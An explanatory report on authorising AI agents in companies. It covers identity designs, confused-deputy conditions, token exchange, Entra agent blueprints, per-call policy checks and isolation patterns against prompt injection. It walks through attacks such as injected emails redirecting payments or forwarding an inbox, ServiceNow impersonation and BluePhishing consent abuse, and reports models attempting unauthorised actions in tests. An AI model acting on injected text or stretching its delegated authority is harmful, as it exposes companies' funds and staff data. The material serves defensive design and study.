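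These models are now old, and newer ones may have better judgement. The tasks were also invented, and GPT-5.2 helped write them and graded the results. Real companies differ about what a manager ought to know. An explicit rule, like the one on external messages that helped in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, might work better than a general request for discretion, but a company can't write one for every combination of recipient and fact.

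In CI-Work, only the model's judgement kept the sensitive items out of the message. A company can make many of those judgements unnecessary by limiting which data the agent can search during a given task. An agent that writes project updates doesn't need to search personnel files, even if the manager using it can open them.

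## Should an agent act with the user's permissions or its own?

A manager's copilot can open personnel files because it works with the manager's permissions. A company could instead give the agent its own account, or an identity that it uses on behalf of a named person. This choice determines what the agent can access, whose name is recorded for its actions, and how the company can revoke its access.

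### Three designs

In the simplest design, the agent acts as the user. It presents a token that looks like the user's own, or it signs in with the user's password, the practice that most worried the OpenID Foundation. The agent can then do whatever the user can do, and the services it connects to can't distinguish between them.

An agent that uses a service account has the same permissions whoever is asking. Administrators have to give the account enough access for its most demanding task, so even the most junior user may be able to use all of that access.

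An agent can also have its own identity and act for a named user. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with existing sign-in standards. The agent's token identifies both the agent and the user, and a service must consider both before granting access.

| Design | What the agent can reach | Whose name the service sees | How to cut off access |
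|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows the user's identity | Everything the user can | The user's | End the user's sessions or change the password |
| Service account | Everything the account can, for every requester | The account's | Disable the account, which stops the agent for everyone |
| Own identity, acting for a named user | What the rules allow that agent and that user together | Both | Disable the agent, or withdraw one user's delegation or one task's token |

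Cutting off an agent that acts with an employee's permissions is less disruptive if the employee connected it through OAuth, because the company can revoke the agent's token without changing the employee's password.

Products often mix these designs, and an agent may use the identity of someone other than the person who started it. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an employee with few permissions who starts an agent that connects to another service using the identity of the colleague who built it. Everyone who can start such an agent gets the builder's access through it, though the company may think its agents are limited to what each user can do.

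### When the agent may do what the user may not

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for a confused deputy. They start with a set *R* of permitted pairs, in which (*a*, *b*) means that *a* may access *b*. Suppose an agent *g* accesses a resource *d* because an authenticated user *u* asked it to. The agent is a confused deputy if

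(*u*, *d*) ∉ *R* but (*g*, *d*) ∈ *R*.

The agent is allowed to access the resource, but the user is not. In their example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access because it also performs administrative tasks. If it runs the query, the employee gets around the database's access rules.

The patching agent described by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies meets the same condition. It has permission to delete the firewall logs, so an employee without that permission can get them deleted by asking the agent to clean them up. This can happen even when the employee is who they claim to be, the agent correctly understands the request, and nobody has hidden instructions in an email.

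Siu and colleagues class this as a failure of *source authorisation*, their test of whether instructions come from an authorised source. But their formula for that test requires only that the source be authenticated, and the employee asking for the salaries is authenticated. The request fails their test of *data isolation* instead, which is whether information may flow between this user and this database. A company that checked only who gave the instructions would therefore miss the failure.

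The condition also covers some legitimate behavior. Hardy's compiler met it whenever it saved usage statistics to a directory that users presumably weren't allowed to write to, even though the engineers wanted it to do so. The condition doesn't cover EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read everything that Copilot fetched. Siu and colleagues treat such attacks as indirect prompt injection, but *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) uses "confused deputy" for these cases, in which injected text leads an agent to misuse authority it legitimately has. A vendor that promises to prevent confused deputies could be using either definition.

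### The intersection rule

One way to stop an agent from lending its authority to a user is to allow only actions that the user, the agent and the task all permit. If *U*, *A* and *T* are the three sets of permissions, the effective permissions are

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*.

Suppose the manufacturer opens its invoice assistant to purchasing staff as well as accounts staff. The task is to prepare a payment draft for one invoice.

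| Permission | Accounts clerk | Purchasing employee | Assistant | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read supplier records | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read earlier payments | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Create a payment draft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Release a payment | Yes | No | No | No |

If the assistant used the clerk's identity, it would have all six permissions, including the power to release payments. With a service account, it would have five, and a purchasing employee could use it to look up suppliers' bank details. Under the intersection rule, it would have four permissions when working for the clerk and only one, reading purchase orders, when working for the purchasing employee.

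The rule would also have saved the firewall logs, since the user had no right to delete them. But it would have blocked the patch too, because an employee outside IT normally can't install software on every device. The point of the agent was to do this without giving employees that power.

The company can solve this by separating the right to request a patch from the right to install one, much as Hardy's compiler needed a similar separation. Any employee may ask for an approved patch, and the agent installs it on its own authority. This is safe only if the agent can do very little else with that authority, so the company would also have to remove the agent's broad write access to the file system.

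For most work, an agent should have its own identity and act within the permissions of a named user. It should exceed that user's permissions only for narrow, fixed jobs that the company is happy to let any permitted requester trigger.

The rule is harder to apply to work that starts without a user. When an invoice arrives at two in the morning, the only person who has asked for anything is the supplier, who has no permissions in the manufacturer's systems. If the rule is taken literally, the intersection is empty and the assistant can do nothing. The manufacturer could name an employee as the user, but the records would then link that employee to drafts created while they slept. It would be more honest to let the assistant act on its own behalf, which OAuth allows, and to rely on tight limits on the agent and the task.

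The intersection rule also does not prevent misuse of permissions that all three sets contain. For example, an agent allowed to draft payments could draft one with a false account number. Preventing this requires limits on what each tool call may contain.

### Passing work to a sub-agent

An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts or calls for the purpose. The same rule can apply at each handover. If *E*₀ is what the first agent may do, then for the *k*th sub-agent in the chain

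*E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ ∩ *A*ₖ ∩ *T*ₖ,

where *A*ₖ is what that sub-agent may do in general and *T*ₖ is what its part of the task needs. Because an intersection is never larger than the sets that go into it, authority can stay the same or shrink along the chain but can't grow.

Suppose the invoice assistant, working for the clerk, asks a sub-agent to match an invoice to a purchase order. The sub-agent can read purchase orders and warehouse delivery records in its other work. The assistant has its four permissions, and the matching job needs only the orders, so

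{mailbox, orders, suppliers, draft} ∩ {orders, deliveries} ∩ {orders} = {orders}.

If a malicious order comment takes control of the sub-agent, the attacker can read purchase orders but can't create a payment draft.

Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 handovers between agents in an invented company with 8,100 possible actions. When the first agent passed on its own token, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100. When a separate program issued a narrower token at each handover, the sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5. These numbers follow almost directly from the set-up, because the first token allowed everything and the jobs were small. The more useful result is that, with narrower tokens, the damage depends on the size of the job rather than the size of the company.

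Narrowing has a drawback. If matching also required delivery records, the assistant couldn't give the sub-agent access to them because it has no access itself. Someone would have to approve a separate grant for the sub-agent or give the assistant access to records it never uses. The second option is easier, but a company that keeps choosing it will end up with an agent with very broad access at the top of the chain. A better design might let the assistant delegate a permission it can't use, but the token system would have to distinguish permission to delegate access from permission to use it.

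### How token exchange works

The intersection rule needs something to enforce it, and the usual candidate is token exchange, in which a program trades one token for a narrower one. Here is how it could work for the invoice assistant:

1. The clerk signs in and approves the assistant's access. The company's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, also checks the assistant's own credential. It then gives the harness a token that names the clerk as the person with the authority and the assistant as the program using it.
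2. To look up a supplier, the harness sends this token to the server and asks for one that covers only reading supplier records for this invoice.
3. The server checks what the clerk, the assistant and the task allow. If all three permit the request, it issues a new token that works only in the supplier system and expires in, say, five minutes.
4. The harness attaches the new token to its request. The supplier system checks that the token is meant for it, is still valid and covers this action, and then applies its own rules to both identities.
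5. If the assistant hands work to a sub-agent, the server issues another token with a smaller scope, which records the sub-agent as well.

The model is not involved in these exchanges. Kasselman and colleagues say it must never have access to credentials, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make it output them.

The exchange is useful even when the harness already has a working token. If each service instead passes on the token it received, every service in the chain gets a credential that works elsewhere, and a thief may find a copy in a log file. Kasselman and colleagues call this forwarding an anti-pattern. Within a service made up of many small programs, they recommend a *transaction token*, which can include details such as the amount of a payment. If the token specifies a £400 payment, someone who steals it can't use it to send £4,000.

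When another organisation runs the service, its authorisation server won't accept the manufacturer's token. The assistant exchanges the token for a signed statement addressed to the other server, then presents that statement there and receives a token that the service accepts. This works only if the other server trusts whoever signed the statement.

Short token lifetimes help because a single step may not fully cancel an agent's access. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may not invalidate tokens already issued to other services, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so responders have to stop the task and revoke the credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that checks permissions only when it starts. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on its old approvals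 for account changes that needed a fresh check each time. With five-minute tokens, an old approval would last five minutes at most, if the server checked permissions again before issuing each new token.

A stolen token can still do damage in five minutes. A company can reduce this risk by binding each token to the program that received it. That program must then prove its identity with a secret key whenever it uses the token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

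### What the standards cover

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released the basic rules for token exchange in 2020. Its documents on using those rules for agents are still drafts, and each expires within six months unless someone updates it.

Kasselman and colleagues, from companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, wrote their draft as individuals. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft under the group's own name. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the document, not that it has approved the recommendations. The draft mostly combines existing standards, and it doesn't explain how to turn a request such as "deal with this invoice" into the list of permissions that the intersection rule needs for *T*.

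*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) covers access across applications. If two applications trust the same sign-in provider, the provider can confirm the user's identity, and one application can then get a token for the other. The IETF's OAuth working group has also adopted this proposal. Other proposals have less support. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed rules for agents acting on users' behalf, but the draft expired in February 2026. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), a first draft from July, combines cross-company identity, evidence of consent and delegation through several agents.

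MCP already has authorisation rules, which were revised in July 2026. They build on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. A client must specify which server a token is for, so a token for the calendar server doesn't work on the payroll server. Dantuluri and Sundi compared these rules with eight requirements for safe delegation.

| Requirement | Does MCP authorisation meet it? |
|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person at every handover | Partly |
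| Narrow permissions at every handover | No |
| Tie each token to the program that received it | Partly |
| Issue short-lived tokens | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | Partly or no |
| Withdraw access promptly everywhere | Partly or no |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | Partly or no |
| Decide on access outside the model | Partly |

Where the table has "partly or no", their paper answers "partly" in one place and "no" in another. But it consistently says that nothing in MCP makes permissions shrink from one agent to the next, which is the most important gap for sub-agents.

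They also examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, and found that none met any of the eight requirements by default. They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three claims to be an authorisation system, so this isn't a flaw in the usual sense. But a developer who follows the defaults gets an agent whose tool calls run without any check on whose authority they use. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits.

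Deployed systems can fall short of even the published rules. In a survey that Dantuluri and Sundi cite, more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a program to show that the gaps can be closed. It issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every tool call. The program has about 160 lines of code and added 2.6 microseconds per decision, so speed isn't a reason to omit such checks. It withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected it to a real toolkit or tested it with a live model, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

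They also report that the program blocks confused deputies, but like the intersection rule, it can do so only when injected text asks for something outside the delegated task.

### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

Microsoft has built separate agent identities into Entra, the directory many companies use to manage staff sign-ins. An agent in Entra Agent ID can sign in as itself, act on behalf of a user, or use a user account created for it, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). A company can therefore build something close to the design Kasselman and colleagues describe, but it can also give an agent broad permissions of its own.

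Each agent identity comes from a *blueprint*, a template that can produce many agents. The blueprint holds the credentials for signing in, and the individual agents hold the permissions. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) notes that every agent must be a "confidential client", meaning a program that can keep its credentials secret. This rules out, for example, putting the credential in an app that anyone can download.

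Separate identities don't fully isolate the agents, though, because they share a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can access all the agents made from it, including those in other organisations. If a supplier sells an agent to 300 companies from one blueprint, an attacker who breaks into the supplier could get whatever access each company gave its copy. Third-party applications already carry the same risk. In a July follow-up, Datadog Security Labs advised companies to limit who can manage blueprints and to review the permissions of agents made from other companies' blueprints.

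### When the identity itself is false

The intersection rule assumes that the user and the agent are who they appear to be. In two published cases, researchers showed how an attacker could violate that assumption.

The first was in ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to handle IT and personnel requests. In January 2026, the security company AppOmni described CVE-2025-12420, a flaw that let a stranger who knew only an employee's email address use the company's AI agents as that employee, bypassing single sign-on and multifactor authentication. The attack worked because ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret for connecting outside services to its assistant, and the software accepted an email address as proof of who was asking.

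AppOmni demonstrated the attack by posing as an administrator and getting an agent to create a new account with full privileges. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would not have helped, because authentication had already failed and the system would have applied the administrator's permissions to the attacker's request. ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the agent used in the demonstration. On 30 October 2025, it updated most of the systems it hosts. It also supplied fixes to customers who run their own systems and said it knew of no attacks.

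In the other case, the false identity would belong to the agent. On 9 November 2026, the security company Proofpoint published a technique it calls BluePhishing. An attacker creates a blueprint in their own Entra organisation and sends an employee a link to Microsoft's genuine consent page. If the employee approves, the attacker can create agent identities inside the employee's company without stealing a password. According to Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026), Entra's agent identities closely follow its older model for applications and inherited many of the same opportunities for abuse. Criminals have used misleading consent requests from applications for years.

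Proofpoint tested BluePhishing only in an experiment, warned Microsoft before publishing, and found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack, according to Antipov's *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) also describes it as a demonstration by researchers. The headline of Fadilpašić's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (2026) is therefore misleading, because it attributes the technique to criminals.

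Antipov reports that one approval could lead to as many as 250 agent identities. But 250 agents with the same permissions can read no more than one of them can, and the damage depends much more on who gives the approval. An ordinary employee can hand over only their own access, while an administrator can approve permissions for the whole organisation. In the experiment, Proofpoint used the new agents to read information about users and groups.

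Two of Proofpoint's other findings are more worrying because they make the problem harder for a company to notice and undo. Entra automatically gave the outside blueprint the right to create agents, and administrators could control the original consent but could not revoke that right separately. In Proofpoint's tests, some permissions that the new agents inherited did not appear in Entra or Microsoft Graph, so an administrator reviewing one of these agents could have underestimated its access.

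Antipov mentions no fix. Proofpoint advises companies to restrict who can approve outside blueprints, check the permissions each one requests, and watch for newly created agents. Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026, which Antipov says could widen the attack surface. Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation*, presents the November changes as a security improvement. Both descriptions may be partly right, because the changes covered agents' permissions as well as the right to create blueprints. A company that wants only its administrators to create blueprints should check its settings.

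## How are permissions narrowed to one task?

OpenAI's invoice agent could pay for the document-signing subscription but had no authority to renew the contract. As OpenAI puts it, "a tool connection is not permission to use every capability it exposes".

Narrow tokens only partly restrict an agent to one task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that an OAuth permission covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, and can't specify the particular transfer a task requires. A five-minute token for creating payment drafts still lets the invoice assistant draft a payment to anyone. A transaction token can restrict the payment to a set amount, but a person or system still has to decide what that amount should be.

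### Why a list of allowed tools is not enough

The simplest way to limit an agent is to choose which tools to connect to it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this capability gating. It differs from per-call authorisation, which decides whether a particular call may run with its arguments. If a developer connects a refund tool and nothing checks the amount or the destination, the model sets both, and the emails it processes from strangers could influence those values.

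Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers choose an agent's tools, but by default none checks argument values against a company's rules before running a call. They may check that an argument has the right type, but that wouldn't catch an attacker's account number entered in place of a legitimate one. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's servers, which the audit did not cover, may run others.

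In a demonstration with a mock merchant system, LangChain ran a call that changed the payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools, and ScopeGate refused it. It applies these rules:

1. The tool must be on the policy's list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as account numbers, must have approved values.
3. Any amount must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
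4. Where the policy requires it, a call that changes something must come with a key that guards against running it twice.
5. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

The third rule is so explicit because an early prototype only compared the amount with the ceiling and let through a value that wasn't a number.

ScopeGate refused all 48 bad calls in a prepared set. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal and had 40 attempts. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test, but ten is too few for a reliable estimate of how often it refuses legitimate calls. A program that wrongly refused a quarter of them would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

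In a companion test, cheap models suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for flagship models. This suggests that companies using cheap models most need such a check, and a company with thousands of invoices to process has an obvious reason to choose one.

ScopeGate would probably have approved the subscription renewal, though. If the vendor is on the approved list and the price is below the ceiling, the renewal passes, because none of the checks depends on the task.

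### A short policy for the invoice assistant

A fuller check considers the principal, the action, the object it affects, the arguments and the current task. It then allows the action, denies it or escalates it to a person to decide. Ordinary code makes this decision, so text in an email can change the model's request but not the rules applied to it.

Suppose the manufacturer's harness opens one task for each invoice and ties it to one purchase order. The principal is the assistant's own account, and when an employee starts the task, the intersection rule applies as well. The rest of the policy could be this short:

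| Rule | Action and object | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice, its order and that supplier's record | The task is still open | Allow |
| 2 | Create a payment draft | The payee is the supplier on the order, the account number matches the supplier's record, all drafts together stay within the order's value, and the reference is the order number | Allow |
| 3 | Create a payment draft | The payee and account number match a supplier record, but the order doesn't cover the payment | Escalate |
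| 4 | Anything else | None | Deny |

The assistant now makes three requests while working on one invoice:

- It asks for a £400 draft to the supplier on the order, using the account number on file. The order is worth £1,000 and earlier drafts total £600, so rule 2 allows it.
- It notices that the document-signing subscription is about to lapse and asks for a £300 draft to that vendor. The vendor has a supplier record, but this order has nothing to do with document signing. Rule 3 sends the request to an accounts employee, who can decide whether the company wants another year.
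- It reads an email saying that the supplier has changed banks, and asks for a draft with the new account number. The number doesn't match the supplier's record, so rule 4 refuses the draft.

The code that makes these checks must look up the account number and the order's value itself. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of a policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because the text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the rule. In this design, the model still matches the invoice to an order, so a forged invoice that quotes a real order could produce a draft, but the money would go to the real supplier.

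### Who writes the rules?

An assistant that handles mail, calendars and files needs different permission rules for almost every request, and nobody can write new ones by hand each time, though it is easy to write four rules for a job that never changes.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) narrows permissions without a written policy, starting from the permissions that each service already publishes for OAuth. It ranks one permission above another if it covers the same operations and more. When an agent submits a plan, a solver finds the set of permissions with the lowest total weight that covers every step. By default, a permission's weight depends on how many operations it allows. The user can refuse the set or grant it once, for the session, or permanently. A checker outside the model then blocks any call that the granted permissions don't cover.

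Zhu and colleagues also asked models to choose the permissions. Three leading models of late 2025 matched the solver's choice in 70% to 83% of cases, and most of their errors gave the agent too much access. Two open models matched it in 20% to 34% of cases. Six ChatGPT and Claude connectors also requested more access than their advertised functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only to read mail but requested permissions that also covered changing and deleting it. The vendors may have corrected this since.

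A task doesn't always have a single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of tasks built from Microsoft Graph's table, and 3% of those built from Google's, two or more sets were sufficient and none contained another. For example, reading a database project's description in Google's system needs either a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565. MiniScope would favour the first by default, but a company more worried about damage than disclosure should choose the second. Xu suggests showing both options to whoever approves the access. Because the tasks came from the tables rather than from real agents, the percentages don't show how often the problem comes up in practice.

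MiniScope also doesn't look at arguments. Once a user lets the agent send mail, it can send mail to anyone.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do check arguments, and they have a model write the rules. The model first reads the user's request and the list of tools, but nothing from outside, and writes a policy such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". As the agent works, the model proposes updates based on what the agent has found. A solver then compares the two versions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the system applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

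*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The model can tighten the rules by itself, but any loosening needs approval. Approval matters because the model that writes the updates reads the same emails as the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that an earlier version of Progent might relax its rules after reading malicious text. The solver now catches such a change, but the approver can still accept it.

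*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which applies a few general rules to every task. It uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules bind everyone and users can't grant access at their own discretion. SEAgent labels each tool, agent and database by properties such as sensitivity and whether its content is trustworthy. A model drafts the labels and people correct them. The rules then allow particular paths between labelled items, block them or require confirmation. For example, one rule blocks sensitive changes after the agent has read unfiltered material from outside. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action, whereas Progent and ScopeGate refuse it.

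The rule about outside material would stop the invoice assistant from working, since its job is to read strangers' emails and then create payment drafts. The manufacturer would need an exception with conditions much like those in rule 2 above.

### How well do these systems work?

Shi et al. and Ji et al. tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of invented office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the data. Shi et al. also used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other settings.

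| System | Who decides what is allowed | Attack success without and with the system | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | The service defines permissions and the user approves them | No attack test | 1% to 6% slower; simulated Gmail users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests |
| Progent | A model writes the rules, and loosening them needs approval | AgentDojo: 39.9% and 1.0%; ASB: 70.3% and 3.9% | About as many tasks completed |
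| SEAgent | People write the rules and correct a model's labels | AgentDojo: 39.1% and 0% | Mixed results in one test; correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% in another |

Progent's figures come from tests that automatically approved every loosening of the policy, so the solver blocked none. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore measures how well the model wrote rules. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, and 2.5% succeeded when the model's first policy stayed unchanged throughout the task.

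SEAgent's results are harder to interpret because Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark to measure how well the agent did ordinary tasks. The 0% result on AgentDojo doesn't show how many AgentDojo tasks the agent could still finish under the same rules.

A policy can also be too permissive even when the attack success rate is low. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AgentDojo task in which the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment. Injected instructions direct the agent to use the same tool to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. If the model ignores them, the benchmark records a failed attack, even if the policy would have allowed the redirected payment.

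Sharma and colleagues therefore ask each defence directly about calls that the agent never made. They give each unneeded call a weight from 1, for a harmless read, to 27, for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. A defence's score, which they call leakage, is

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls it allows) ÷ (total weight of unneeded calls offered).

Suppose there are nine unneeded reads with a combined weight of 9, and one unneeded payment with a weight of 27. A defence that allows only the reads leaks 9/36, or 25%, while one that allows only the payment leaks 27/36, or 75%.

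Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including Progent and the Auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Two had almost the same leakage, but one completed 37 percentage points more tasks than the other. Another was strict partly because it refused calls that the task allowed. Leakage also changed with the model making the decisions, and even when the researchers asked the same questions again. A company that lets a model write or apply its rules should therefore test that specific model more than once.

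### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

An agent may legitimately need to read confidential files and to email customers. If it does one after the other, it can send a confidential file to a customer without breaking a rule about either action. Small payments can also add up to a large sum without any one of them breaking a rule, as with the 200 false invoices that were each under the £1,000 limit.

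*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that restricts an agent according to what it has already done in a session. The system records the kinds of action the agent has taken, and keeps this record outside the model. A security team lists pairs of actions that must not occur together. If the list pairs reading confidential files with sending messages outside the company, an agent that has read a confidential file can't then send an outside message. The team can also prohibit longer sequences, to block detours such as copying a file into a new document before sending it. Cumulative limits apply too, for example to irreversible actions. Sub-agents inherit the record and whatever remains of the limits, so an agent can't get round the restrictions by delegating.

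Muruaga proves that this works if the list is complete, meaning that every forbidden result requires at least one listed pair of actions. The agent would have to take both actions to reach that result, and the system refuses whichever comes second. The proof is sound, but completeness is a strong assumption. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of them succeeded.

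The lists were short, with three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences for each area of work, but someone has to foresee every forbidden result.

Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly into the agent's work on AgentDojo, so the test didn't depend on the model resisting the attack. Data theft fell to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of work. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The system was weakest against attacks that needed only one harmful action, because there was no combination of actions to forbid. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of direct attacks of this kind still worked.

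The agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them. With approvals, the rate fell most on Slack tasks, from 73% to 60%.

Muruaga also ran an older version of Progent with handwritten rules. Both systems stopped every attack in that comparison, and their completion rates for banking and office tasks were within two percentage points of each other. On this benchmark, careful rules about arguments worked about as well as a list of forbidden pairs.

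A forbidden pair would stop the invoice assistant from doing its job, because the assistant has to read a supplier's record before it drafts a payment. It could leak another supplier's bank details in the payment reference, but Rule 2 prevents this by fixing the reference to the order number. A company can't fix the body of an email in the same way because it is free text, so a forbidden pair may be the better choice for email.

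Muruaga's record also resets with each session, so an agent whose memory persists could read a file on Monday and send its contents on Tuesday. Separate agents can create a similar gap when one can read and another can send. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across a company's agents at the design stage, so that the company can add approvals or remove permissions.

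### When nobody knows what the task will need

Ji and colleagues count any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request as a misuse of privilege, but they acknowledge that this minimum is "often not known in advance".

Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to do whatever is in Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week". At first, the agent needs permission only to find that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack, so the agent then needs permission to read more mail and use Slack. One of the recent messages contains an injected request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Alice's request and the attacker's both reach the agent as email text, and both would require looser rules. Progent's solver can detect that the rules would be loosened, but it can't determine which request reflects what the user wants. The agent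 can't finish the task if every loosening is refused, but approving them all could let the attack through.

Another option is to set the limit before the agent reads anything from outside. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents by predicting what access the task will need and basing the limit on that prediction. Injected text can't influence a prediction made before the agent reads it, but a task like Alice's would soon need more access than the limit allows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may be for more access than the user intended.

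A company can at least limit what the agent may do across the whole job. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes maximum permissions for each role and narrower ones for each task, and Progent supports standing rules that a task's policy can't override. A rule against emailing outsiders would protect the inbox even if the user carelessly approved the attacker's request, but it would also stop the agent when Alice's list included writing to a customer.

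The published results probably understate this difficulty. Shi and colleagues say their fixed policies worked well partly because many AgentDojo requests state a clear goal. Only 6% of Progent's proposed updates would have loosened the rules, but that share would probably be higher at a company whose staff give agents vague requests such as "deal with whatever Alice needs."

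## Can a system be built so that untrusted text cannot trigger privileged actions?

One way to handle vague requests is to limit an agent to what the author of the text it is processing is allowed to do. David C recommends a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop "to that of the party" whose information it processes. An agent processing Alice's to-do list could then do whatever Alice is allowed to do, but it could do almost nothing when processing a stranger's email.

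Taken literally, the rule would stop the invoice assistant from doing its job. Once the assistant opened a supplier's email, it could do only what that supplier can do in the manufacturer's systems. Suppliers can comment on their own orders and update their contact details, so the assistant couldn't look up bank details or create a payment draft.

The idea is older than language models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects it with Biba's integrity model from the 1970s. In one version of that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level and may no longer change anything above it. Several recent designs make this practical for agents by splitting the system into one part that reads untrusted text and loses its privileges, and another that keeps its privileges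 and never sees the text.

### Two models instead of one

In 2023, Willison proposed such a split using two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but doesn't read untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software carries values between them.

In the invoice assistant, the planning model would call the quarantined model to extract the amount from an email. The software would store the result under a name such as AMOUNT. The planning model could put that name in a tool call without receiving the value, which the software would fill in when the call ran.

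Instructions hidden in the email can still manipulate the quarantined model, but that model can't act on them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses agents of this kind whose plan is fixed in advance and concludes that an injection can't add a tool call to the plan, though it can corrupt an answer that the plan later uses.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this design and five related ones. All six limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text.

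| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It can't adapt to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before any untrusted text arrives | The text can change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious file can get itself marked as an invoice |
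| Two models | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text | The second model's answers can be wrong |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | The data can still change the content of a message |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | It addresses malicious text in the prompt, not in later data |

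The patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe are designed to prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. The researchers think a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. A company therefore has to decide what its agent is for before it can choose a pattern.

### CaMeL and FIDES

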